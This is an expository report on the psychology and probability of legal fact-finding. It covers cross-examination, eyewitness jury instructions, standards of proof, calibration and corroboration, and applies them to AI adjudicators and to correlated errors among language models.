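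Jurors may also fail to see why what the questioning reveals is important. Devenport, Stinson and colleagues (2002), in *How effective are the cross-examination and expert testimony safeguards*, showed 800 mock jurors a videotaped trial that included information about the police lineup. In some versions the lineup had unsuitable fillers, biased instructions to the witness, or a more suggestive way of presenting its members. Jurors recognized the problem with the fillers but were only minimally sensitive to the other two. One likely reason is that a lineup is obviously unfair when the suspect stands out, but few people know how much it matters that an officer failed to say the culprit might be absent. The experiment did not compare trials with and without cross-examination, but it suggests that a lawyer who brings out a flaw in the procedure may still have to explain why it is a flaw.

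Questions can mislead jurors even when the answers reveal nothing. Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990), in *Dirty tricks of cross-examination*, had mock jurors read a transcript of a rape trial in which the cross-examiner's question implied something discreditable about a witness, without offering evidence. The question damaged an expert's credibility even if the expert denied the suggestion or the judge upheld an objection to the question, but it did not affect the alleged victim's credibility. Jurors may have assumed that a lawyer would not ask such a question about an expert without some basis.

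Lawyers have no duty to make their questions informative for the jury. *Avoiding the Wrecking Ball of a Disastrous Cross Examination*, by Caldwell and Elliot, advises trial lawyers to pursue realistic goals, keep control of the witness and build rapport with the jurors. This is sensible advice for winning a case, but lawyers can control honest and dishonest witnesses alike.

### Cross-examination as a deterrent

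Defenders of cross-examination can reply that much of its benefit comes before anyone testifies. A witness who expects hostile questions may decide not to lie, and a party whose story would be discredited may settle or drop the case. The experiments could not detect this benefit, because the researchers decided who would lie or chose witnesses who had no reason to. Without cross-examination, courts might hear more lies even if jurors became no worse at detecting them.

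The argument that cross-examination deters lying is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the lies people decided not to tell. The threat of cross-examination can also silence honest people. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski note in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* (2005) that the prospect of hostile questions about her sexual past can deter a victim of sexual assault from pursuing a case. Deterrence makes the testimony that courts hear more reliable only if it keeps out a larger share of false accounts than of true ones. This is more likely when the questioner can check the answers, because liars then have more to fear than honest witnesses. If a lawyer can only make witnesses uncomfortable, a confident liar may be less afraid than an anxious victim.

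### New Jersey's instructions and their predecessor

A judge's instructions can give jurors knowledge about eyewitnesses that they lack, without disturbing the witness's memory. The most common in the United States is the Telfaire instruction, named after a 1972 federal appeal, in which the judge asks jurors to consider factors such as the lighting, the distance and the time before the identification. Leverick's *Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification Evidence* (2016) reports the criticism that the instruction does not explain how these factors affect reliability, and wrongly seems to link a witness's confidence with accuracy.

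New Jersey introduced more detailed instructions in 2012, after its Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Henderson*. In the Henderson instructions, judges tell jurors that memory does not work like a video recording and that a lineup should have at least six people or photographs. They also describe the effects of stress, weapons and disguises.

Papailiou and colleagues tested these instructions with their filmed murder trial, and they also describe two earlier experiments. Greene tested the Telfaire instruction with a videotaped trial. Pawlenko and colleagues showed some of their 293 students 24 slides on how to evaluate an eyewitness, then had all of the students read about a murder trial. The table gives the percentage of participants who convicted in each experiment.

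| Experiment | Guidance | Strong identification | Weak identification | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | No Telfaire instruction | 41 | 3 | 38 |
| Greene | Telfaire instruction | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Standard instruction | 26 | 23 | 3 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Henderson instructions | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | about 30 | about 30 | about 0 |
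| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slides | 55 | 16 | 39 |

Greene's mock jurors distinguished well between the strong and weak identifications without the Telfaire instruction, but hardly at all with it. The Henderson instructions did not change a difference that was already small. Of the three interventions, only the slides made participants more sensitive to the quality of the identification, raising convictions when it was strong and lowering them when it was weak.

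Papailiou and colleagues suggest several reasons why the Henderson instructions failed. The instructions warn that "high levels of stress" impair memory but don't define a high level, so a cautious juror might find a problem in almost any identification. Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the weak identification in this experiment broke clear rules, such as the minimum of six photographs. Length may also matter, since the judge took about 15 minutes to read the instructions in a trial that lasted little more than half an hour. Or jurors may have concluded that the judge distrusted this eyewitness because he or she spent so long on the weaknesses of eyewitnesses in general. The students who viewed slides before reading about the case had less reason to take the slides as a hint from the judge.

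Other researchers found that the Henderson instructions did little to improve jurors' sensitivity. Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, showed a simulated trial to 468 adults eligible for jury service. The instructions made them more skeptical of the identification in general, but this skepticism did not carry over to their verdicts. Jones, Bergold and Penrod examined eight features of identifications separately in two experiments, and neither the features nor the instructions influenced jurors. The instructions helped only when the researchers combined several features into an extremely good or extremely poor identification. Most disputed identifications probably fall between these extremes, where jurors need the most help.

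*The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence* (2020) tested instructions from the Australian state of Victoria and found the same problem as in New Jersey. Suggestive police procedures made participants less able to tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, and the instructions did not correct this. The researchers used a statistical method that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, rather than just failing to detect one.

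### Evidence that instructions can work

Leverick argues that scholars dismissed jury instructions too quickly. She found five studies in peer-reviewed journals and considered most of them too flawed to rely on. Many used students as mock jurors and had no deliberation. In one study with deliberation, 27 of 30 mock juries acquitted, so an instruction could hardly have reduced convictions further.

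Her criticism also changes how one reads Greene's result. In that trial, a bar employee testified only that the defendant "might have" thrown the bottle that blinded a customer, and there was no other evidence against him. In the "strong" version, the witness had a clear view in good light but was no surer of what she had seen. Under a standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, acquittal was arguably correct in both versions. If so, the instruction brought verdicts closer to what the law requires, even though the gap between the versions shrank. Verdicts are an imperfect measure of sensitivity because jurors can believe one witness much more than another and still find that neither is enough to convict.

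The experiment by Papailiou and colleagues was limited instead by its small groups, with only 80 to 88 participants for each combination of instruction and identification. The margin of error for the change in the gap is therefore about ±16 percentage points. The results are good evidence that the Henderson instructions made jurors more skeptical, but they don't rule out a moderate gain in sensitivity.

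Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023) did find a gain in a much larger study, *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*. They wrote short instructions that told jurors to discount a witness's confidence in court and focus on her confidence at the lineup, and explained why. In their first experiment, with 1,614 participants, the instructions reduced guilty votes, but general skepticism about witnesses could explain that. In the second, 2,911 participants saw witnesses who had been either confident or unsure at the lineup. Participants distinguished between them better when the judge both gave the reasons and directed jurors to use them, with wording such as "You should consider".

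These jurors had an easier task than those who heard the Henderson instructions, because they had to find one fact in the testimony and the judge had told them what it meant. The researchers varied the fact the instructions described, so the result does not show that jurors became better at judging eyewitnesses in general. But the instructions addressed a real weakness, because mock jurors otherwise tend to give confidence in court at least as much weight as confidence at the lineup.

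*Keep it simple* reports a compatible result from three experiments in which participants saw the lineup photographs. A shortened version of the Henderson instructions reduced the influence of a witness's high confidence in court. Simple directions from an eyewitness expert helped participants even more to consider when a witness had expressed confidence.

Papailiou and colleagues propose that judges read only the parts of a long warning that apply to flaws in the case. In their experiment, this would have meant giving the Henderson instructions for the weak identification and the standard instruction for the strong one. If jurors had reacted as they did in the study, 9 percent would have convicted on the weak identification and 26 percent on the strong one, a gap of 17 points instead of 3. The gap would have widened because the judge recognized the bad lineup, not because jurors had become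 better at recognizing one. This works only if judges can recognize bad lineups, and Leverick cites growing evidence that many judges also hold mistaken beliefs about eyewitnesses.

### Expert testimony about memory

An expert witness can explain the research in more depth than a judge, and the other side can challenge the explanation. The National Research Council preferred expert testimony to jury instructions for explaining the research, according to *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*. But in the experiment reported in that paper, neither expert testimony nor jury instructions affected jurors' assessments.

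Expert testimony has sometimes helped jurors with particular problems. In the 800-juror experiment by Devenport and colleagues, it made jurors more sensitive to biased lineup instructions, but not to unsuitable fillers or a suggestive presentation. Jurors had already recognized the unsuitable fillers without help, which fits the idea that expert testimony is most useful where common sense fails. That idea does not explain why the expert failed to help with the presentation. Devenport's dissertation on the same question, *Does expert psychological testimony improve juror sensitivity to lineup suggestiveness*, found no evidence that an expert increased either sensitivity or skepticism.

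Who calls the expert may also matter. Papailiou and colleagues describe research by Cutler and others in which an expert for one side made jurors more sensitive, while a court-appointed expert only made them more skeptical. The proposed explanation is that people accept a neutral authority's warning wholesale, but think harder about a partisan's warning and compare it with the facts of the case. If this is right, a fact-finder may apply a warning less carefully when it trusts the source more.

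Jurors may learn from an expert or an instruction that stress can impair memory, but this general fact doesn't establish whether a particular witness was too stressed to remember a face. An expert who examines the lineup and finds that only one man matched the witness's description provides evidence about the case itself.

### Telling fact-finders to disregard evidence

Judges sometimes have to tell jurors to ignore something they have already heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, found that inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and that an instruction to disregard it did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains the ruling, depending on the reason given. According to Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind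 the Curtain*, instructions to ignore evidence against a defendant worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence was obtained illegally. Jurors may think an illegal search is a poor reason to ignore the evidence it produced.

Some jurors barely notice an instruction. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* describes an experiment in which the judge warned mock jurors about misinformation. The warning did not affect their memory errors or decisions. When asked to summarize the judge's instructions, only 6.5 percent mentioned the warning, and 25 percent later said they did not remember receiving it.

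Courts generally assume that judges are better than jurors at ignoring inadmissible evidence. Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and his colleagues tested this at five judicial conferences. They gave judges written cases, some of which included inadmissible information, and compared the rulings.

In one case, a schoolteacher had lost an arm in a traffic accident, and judges had to set damages for pain and suffering. Some judges learned how much the teacher had demanded in failed settlement talks and received a reminder that the talks were inadmissible. Judges who learned of a $10 million demand awarded $2.2 million on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who heard no figure. In a separate comparison, a demand of $175,000 reduced the average award from about $1.4 million to $612,000. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number encountered earlier.

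In another case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him at a breakfast meeting that he would get a producer credit. Of the judges who knew only the admissible evidence, 56 percent ruled for him. Before ruling, other judges heard a tape of him telling his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of those who held that the tape was privileged and therefore inadmissible, only 29 percent ruled for him. That was close to the 25 percent among judges who admitted the tape, though there were only 12 of them.

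The judges could not disregard the tape of the consultant talking to his lawyer, but it probably made their findings more accurate, because he had admitted that his claim was false. The law excludes such conversations so that clients can speak freely to their lawyers, even if findings are sometimes less accurate as a result. The settlement demand was less informative, since a plaintiff can name any figure. Judges who fail to disregard excluded evidence therefore always break the rules, but this does not always make their findings less accurate.

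Judges were also influenced by an alleged rape victim's sexual history and a plaintiff's criminal record, but they ignored a confession that police had obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Wistrich and colleagues warn that judges may not be able to tell which evidence they can ignore, and recommend that judges consider withdrawing from a case after learning something important that they are not allowed to use.

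A developer of an automated adjudicator can avoid this problem more easily than a court can. A separate program or person can decide what is admissible and delete the rest before the model receives the file. The developer can also run the same case with and without the excluded item to test whether an instruction to ignore it works. Wistrich and colleagues needed two groups of judges to make that comparison, because a judge who has heard a tape cannot then decide the case as if he or she had not. Deletion is reliable only if it is complete, since a later document may repeat or hint at the excluded material.

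### Warnings compared with new information

A warning to be careful with eyewitnesses can make a fact-finder demand more evidence, but it gives no reason to demand more from a mistaken witness than from an accurate one. A specific rule, such as the one about confidence at the lineup, can improve decisions if the relevant fact is already in the record and the fact-finder has been misusing it. If the record supports both accounts equally well, no instruction can show which is true, and the fact-finder needs new information, such as a recording of the lineup, the maintenance log for the parking lot, or an answer that someone can check.

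The human experiments suggest, but cannot confirm, three predictions about AI judges. A general warning in a model's prompt should reduce its acceptance of true and false claims by similar amounts. A specific rule should widen the gap between the two acceptance rates, but only when the record contains the fact the rule refers to. A procedure that obtains a new, checkable fact should widen the gap even when the original record was evenly balanced.

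Markowitz and Levine's experiment gives some support to the first part of the prediction, because the theories of deception they gave to language models changed the models' truth bias much more than their accuracy. Models may also respond better than jurors, because a model can reread a long instruction instead of forgetting it, and its training may already cover eyewitness memory well enough that a brief warning leads it to examine the lineup more closely.

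A developer could test this prediction by giving a model cases with known answers in four versions: with no guidance, with a general warning, with a specific rule, and with an additional verified fact. The prediction would be wrong if the general warning widened the gap between the model's ratings of true and false claims as much as the additional fact did.

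## Probability analysis of confidence, burden of proof and corroboration

A fact-finder that has obtained new information still has to decide how much weight to give it. Probability theory gives exact answers to parts of this problem: how to interpret a source's stated confidence, how sure to be before accepting a claim, and how much a second source adds to the first. These answers are only as accurate as their inputs, and researchers first measured many of those inputs for language models in 2025 and 2026.

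### Correcting confidence by track record

Suppose a source has been "90 percent sure" of 1,000 past claims, and 700 of them turned out to be true. The next time it says 90 percent, a judge who knows nothing else about the claim should treat it as 70 percent likely. The claim is then about 2.3 times as likely to be true as false, rather than nine times. The same correction can raise the estimate above the source's stated confidence. A judge could treat "20 percent" from the hesitant eyewitnesses in Helm and Chen's figures as about 65 percent.

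The record has to be long enough and concern similar claims. If the source had made only ten such claims and seven were true, its real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. If 700 of 1,000 were true, the range would be 67 to 73 percent. Even a long record on arithmetic problems is a poor guide to how often a model is right about missing parcels.

A scoring rule can give a source a reason to state its confidence honestly. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A source that says 90 percent gets a penalty of 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. If its claims are true with probability q and it states probability p, its average penalty is

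q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The source's choice of p affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Honesty therefore gives the lowest average penalty, and a rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The source that is right 70 percent of the time averages a penalty of 0.25 if it says 90 percent and 0.21 if it says 70. An unsquared difference would reward exaggeration, because the same source would average 0.42 for honestly saying 70 percent and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

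The Brier score also rewards a source for distinguishing its more reliable claims from its less reliable ones. Suppose half of a source's claims are true 95 percent of the time and the other half 45 percent of the time. If it says "70 percent" for every claim, it is calibrated and its average score is 0.21. If it says "95 percent" for the first half and "45 percent" for the second, its average score improves to about 0.15.

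Scoring works only if someone later finds out what was true and the source cares about its score. A defendant who faces prison will care more about the verdict than about a score. A developer can train a model to minimize its Brier score, but if the training also rewards the model for winning arguments, the two incentives may conflict.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used the Brier score to test a common substitute for stated confidence, which is to ask a model the same question many times and treat the share of matching answers as a probability. On graduate-level science questions with four options, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 averaged a penalty of 0.42 over sets of 50 answers. A source that said "50 percent" every time would have averaged 0.25. In 77 percent of the sets, at least 80 percent of the answers matched, and the most common answer was wrong in 48 percent of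 those sets. More consistent answers were still more often right for every model and benchmark that Ding tested. But a judge who had this track record should treat an answer that GPT-4.1 gives at least 80 percent of the time on such questions as about 52 percent likely to be right.

### How sure to be before accepting a claim

The right standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly accepting a claim, C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it, and p the probability that it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because it is a mistake only if the claim is false. Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C2. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which is the case when p is above the threshold

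p* = C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability threshold for accepting it is 0.5, which fits the "more likely than not" standard for civil claims. If wrongly accepting it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Lawyers often link proof beyond a reasonable doubt to the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted.

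The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how the probabilities of guilt are distributed among defendants, so a threshold of 0.91 does not always produce a ratio of ten to one. Suppose 100 defendants are each 95 percent likely to be guilty and another 100 are each 60 percent likely. A court with this threshold would convict the first group and acquit the second. On average, it would convict five innocent people and free 60 guilty ones, a ratio of 12 to 1. If the second group were only 20 percent likely to be guilty, the ratio would be 4 to 1.

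### What people think the verbal standards mean

Courts state standards of proof in words, and people disagree about what the words mean. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes surveys by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, who asked judges, jurors and students to express the standards as probabilities. For proof beyond a reasonable doubt, judges and students averaged 89 percent and jurors averaged 79. For the civil standard, judges averaged 61 percent, while jurors and students averaged 73. The jurors' averages for the two standards were only six points apart, but the surveys included just 69 jurors, all from one Illinois county.

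The same article describes a robbery case in Washington, D.C. The victim picked a boy from photographs about a month after the robbery and rated her certainty "seven or eight" out of ten. No other evidence linked him to the crime. An appeals court overturned the finding of guilt by two votes to one. The majority relied partly on the survey of judges and said that very few, if any, would accept 80 percent as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, although about a third of the judges surveyed had given that figure. The court was also comparing the victim's confidence with the probability of guilt, which is a different quantity. Witnesses who say "seven or eight" may be right more or less often than 70 to 80 percent of the time, and only a track record of such witnesses can show which.

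Stating the standard of proof as a number seems to influence jurors more than rewording its legal definition. Kagehiro and Stanton found in 1985 that different legal definitions did not change students' verdicts in mock trials, but that students acquitted more often when the standard was stated as a percentage and raised from 51 to 71 to 91. A later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reached the same conclusion about both kinds of definition. American and English courts have nevertheless firmly opposed putting numbers on the standard.

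The wording of a reasonable doubt instruction may affect the standard of proof much less than one experiment seems to show. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, tested definitions on 200 people eligible for jury service in Britain. Those who read about "proof" that would make a reasonable person "willing to act" gave an average answer of 89 percent, and those who read about "doubt" that would make a reasonable person "hesitate to act" gave an average of 40 percent. But the first group was saying how much proof would make them willing to convict, and the second how much doubt would make them hesitate. A person who hesitates at 40 percent doubt may require 60 percent proof, so the real difference could be much smaller than 49 points. The second group's answers also varied far more, which suggests that people understood the question in different ways.

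A developer can avoid much of this confusion by giving an automated adjudicator a numerical threshold. If the prompt contains only the words "beyond a reasonable doubt", the developer would have to test the model on cases with known probabilities to find out what threshold it applies.

### Objections to thresholds

A probability threshold leads to odd verdicts when the only evidence is statistical. *Legal Probabilism* discusses three imaginary cases. In the first, a bus hits a color-blind woman in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80 percent of the buses and Red Bus owns the rest. In the second, 1,000 people watch a rodeo that only 499 paid to enter, and the organizers sue one of them. In the third, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and prosecutors charge one prisoner without knowing whether he took part. The probabilities of liability or guilt (80, 50.1 and 99 percent) all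 exceed the usual thresholds, but many people feel that the defendant should not lose.

Some defenders of thresholds answer that this feeling is a bias, because people readily accept eyewitness testimony that is less reliable than the statistics. Others argue that a court could lower its estimate when other evidence is missing, because a plaintiff who relies on market share alone may not have looked for a timetable or a driver's log. This argument works for the bus case but not for the prisoner case, which assumes that no further evidence about the prisoner exists.

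*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* proposes that civil courts compare the probabilities of the two sides' accounts instead of measuring one account against 50 percent. This helps with claims that have several parts. Suppose a plaintiff must prove two unrelated facts, each 70 percent likely. Each fact meets the civil standard, but the probability that both are true is only 49 percent. If the defendant's account is that the first fact is true and the second false, its probability is 21 percent, so the plaintiff wins the comparison. The drawback is that a court may accept an account that is more likely false than true.

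Deciding cases by market share would also distort incentives. Blue Bus would pay for every accident without a witness and Red Bus would pay for none, so Red Bus would have less reason to drive carefully. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) uses such effects to criticize the 50 percent rule more broadly. He argues that much of the rule's appeal comes from 50 percent being an obvious number, and that courts should set the standard by how it affects people's behavior before any dispute arises. A low standard deters more harm but also discourages lawful activity, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of lawsuits.

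Kaplow compares verdicts to medical treatment. Nobody would want doctors to operate whenever a disease is more likely than not, without considering how much surgery helps the sick and hurts the healthy. He also rejects the argument that high stakes alone justify a high standard of proof. The formula supports this, since multiplying the harm from both types of error by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

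The formula can account for part of Kaplow's criticism. C1 can include the value of the lawful activity that people give up, and C2 can include the harm done by people a higher standard fails to deter. But these effects depend on how many people change their behavior because of the rule, which can't be determined from a single case file. The people responsible for an automated adjudicator would therefore do better to set a threshold for each type of dispute in advance than to let the model estimate these effects case by case.

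### What an AI needs to use a threshold

An automated adjudicator can use a threshold properly only if its probabilities are calibrated. If they are, then on average at most a fifth of the claims it accepts at an 80 percent threshold should be false. If it used GPT-4.1's rate of agreement as the probability, about half of the answers it accepted on Ding's science questions would be wrong.

Someone must also assign the burden of proof. Suppose a model estimates a 60 percent probability that a disputed parcel arrived. If the seller has to prove to a standard of 91 percent that it arrived, the buyer gets a refund. If the buyer has to prove to the same standard that it didn't arrive, the seller keeps the money. At this standard, the burden determines the outcome whenever the probability of arrival is between 9 and 91 percent. If the prompt is only to decide who is right, the model has to assign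 the burden itself.

The system needs a way to record that a claim is unproven. A buyer who says a parcel never arrived may lose the case if they cannot meet the standard of proof, but the record should not state that the parcel arrived. Another system could later treat that statement as a finding that the buyer lied.

*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports an experiment with a system of AI agents that assigned blame and could also return an "unresolved" verdict. The researchers gradually removed the physical evidence, with and without giving the system access to beliefs about what had happened. Without access, the loss of evidence led only to more unresolved verdicts. With access, the system blamed the wrong party in some of the cases it would otherwise have left unresolved, and did so more often as more evidence was removed. The beliefs did not increase the number of correct verdicts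 at any level of physical evidence. An "unresolved" option is therefore not enough to prevent wrongful blame if the system can also base a verdict on weak information.

If a person can review unresolved cases, how often the system should ask for a review depends on the loss assigned to a review. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim has a loss of 10, wrongly rejecting it has a loss of 1, and a review that always finds the truth has a loss of 0.5. The system should accept the claim if its probability is above 95 percent and reject it if the probability is below 50 percent, because the expected loss from a mistake is then below 0.5. Otherwise, it should ask for a review.

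### Corroboration rules in law

Some legal systems have required more than one source of evidence, however convincing the first one was. In medieval and early modern Europe, courts that followed Roman-canon law generally needed two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a serious crime. If they had only one eyewitness, they could torture the suspect to get a confession. The rule protected people from a single lying witness, but it also led courts to seek worse evidence. The United States Constitution similarly requires two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court, to convict someone of treason.

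Scotland requires corroboration in ordinary criminal cases. To convict someone of rape, prosecutors need two sources of evidence that the act took place, that there was no consent and that the accused was the perpetrator, according to the *Statement on Lord Advocate references to the Court of Appeal* from Scotland's prosecution service, COPFS. Under a 1997 ruling, a second witness who saw the alleged victim in distress soon afterward could corroborate her lack of consent but not her account of what happened. Seven judges overruled that decision in October 2023, as the Judiciary of Scotland's *Lord Advocate's Reference No. 1 of 2023* explains.

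In October 2024, a majority of nine judges went further and held that a statement an alleged victim makes to someone soon after the event can be corroboration even if she was not distressed. The Herald reported that such a statement can help prove both the crime and who committed it. Barclay's *Corroboration case is Lord Carloway's magnum opus* quotes the senior judge's view that justice suffers when rules prevent courts from freely considering all relevant testimony. Scottish Legal News' *Sexual offences* reports that one judge warned against effectively abolishing corroboration of the perpetrator's identity.

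A statement made soon after an alleged attack is useful evidence against the suggestion that a woman invented her accusation months later. But it is not independent of her testimony, because both come from her. If she was mistaken about who attacked her, she would have given a friend the same wrong name. Jennifer Thompson's three identifications of Ronald Cotton likewise all depended on one person's memory.

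### When more witnesses prove less

Suppose each witness asserts a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1. One witness's assertion is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9. If three independent witnesses assert the claim, the odds are multiplied by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729.

Now add a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that makes every witness assert the claim whether or not it is true. All of them might have read the same false news report, for example. If n witnesses all assert the claim, they multiply the odds by

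(0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01)

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Odds multiplied by, with a 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 81 | 41 |
| 3 | 729 | 67 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 59 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 36 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.5 |

A 1 percent chance of a shared fault hardly matters with one witness, because an ordinary mistake is more likely. But three independent witnesses who each assert a false claim 10 percent of the time would all do so only 0.1 percent of the time. The shared fault is then the more likely source of error, and adding witnesses does not reduce it. With enough witnesses, unanimity itself becomes a reason for suspicion. Fifty independent witnesses who each miss a true claim 10 percent of the time would all assert it only about 0.5 percent of the time, so a shared fault is the more likely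 explanation if they all agree.

Because of the fault, the witnesses all assert a false claim together at least 1 percent of the time, so their combined testimony can multiply the odds of the claim by at most 100. This limit matters most for improbable claims. If a claim starts out 1 percent likely, three such witnesses raise it to about 40 percent, and no number of them could raise it to 91 percent.

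A dissenting witness can make the others more convincing. If nine out of ten witnesses assert the claim and one denies it, the fault cannot have occurred, because it would have made all ten assert it. The odds that the claim is true are then multiplied by about 43 million, compared with 36 if all ten agree. This result depends on the fault making every witness assert the claim. If it made each witness assert the claim 90 percent of the time, a single dissent would not rule it out, and the odds would be multiplied by about 100 whether or not one witness dissented.

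*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applied this kind of analysis to police lineups. Gunn and colleagues estimated from experiments that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They assumed that a biased lineup leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not, and that half of all suspects are guilty. If 1 percent of lineups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues acknowledged that police might run a biased lineup for some witnesses and a fair one for others, which would make unanimity less suspicious.

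They also cite an ancient Jewish rule that the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 in ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. They think the rule makes sense as protection against a shared fault. The Talmud gives a different reason, that the court must delay the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defense. The two reasons may be related, since a court in which nobody has argued for the defendant may have overlooked something.

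### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies may share faults because they were trained on similar text or because a misleading question leads them all to the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

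The figure was higher for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of them, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model to trust.

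Other researchers have measured the correlation between models' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had them decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts.

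If n models have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent models. The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Study | Models | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges built from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
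| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Fifteen small models | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The correlations are not strictly comparable, because some concern right and wrong answers and others the size of numerical errors. Hard questions also lead models to make errors together, even when the models are not otherwise similar. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among questions that people found about equally hard. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty accounted for little of it. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. But in the study of numerical estimates, removing the questions with suspicious answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent.

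Agreement among models is still useful evidence. The majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 72 percent of the time, and their unanimous answers were right 90.9 percent of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. A user who assumed independence would therefore expect one error in 10,000 unanimous answers, when there would be about 900.

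Some models' errors are only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 questions, compared with 0.90 for the weaker models in the study. In the forecasting study, however, the errors of Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but the contrast suggests that two models' errors can be nearly independent on one task and not on another.

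Correlations between pairs can also miss a fault shared by a whole group. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2 percent). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2.3 percent. The models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer to each of these problems. But if all the models in a group asserted a claim in 5 percent of the cases where it was false, their agreement could multiply the odds that the claim was true by at most 20.

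### What counts as independent corroboration for an AI

A second model corroborates the first to the extent that it is more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. The value of its agreement therefore depends on how often both models accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for this rate. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of r, both accept a false claim with probability 0.01 + 0.09 × r. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models, which gives a probability of about 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for independent models.

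If each model also accepts 90 percent of true claims, with errors that are equally correlated, both accept a true claim about 86 percent of the time. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by 86/6, or about 14, instead of the 81 expected if their errors were independent. One model alone would multiply the odds by 9, so the second adds a factor of only 1.6. Asking the same model again adds even less. In the study of numerical estimates, repeated answers from one model had errors correlated at about 0.9. At that correlation, the second answer would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

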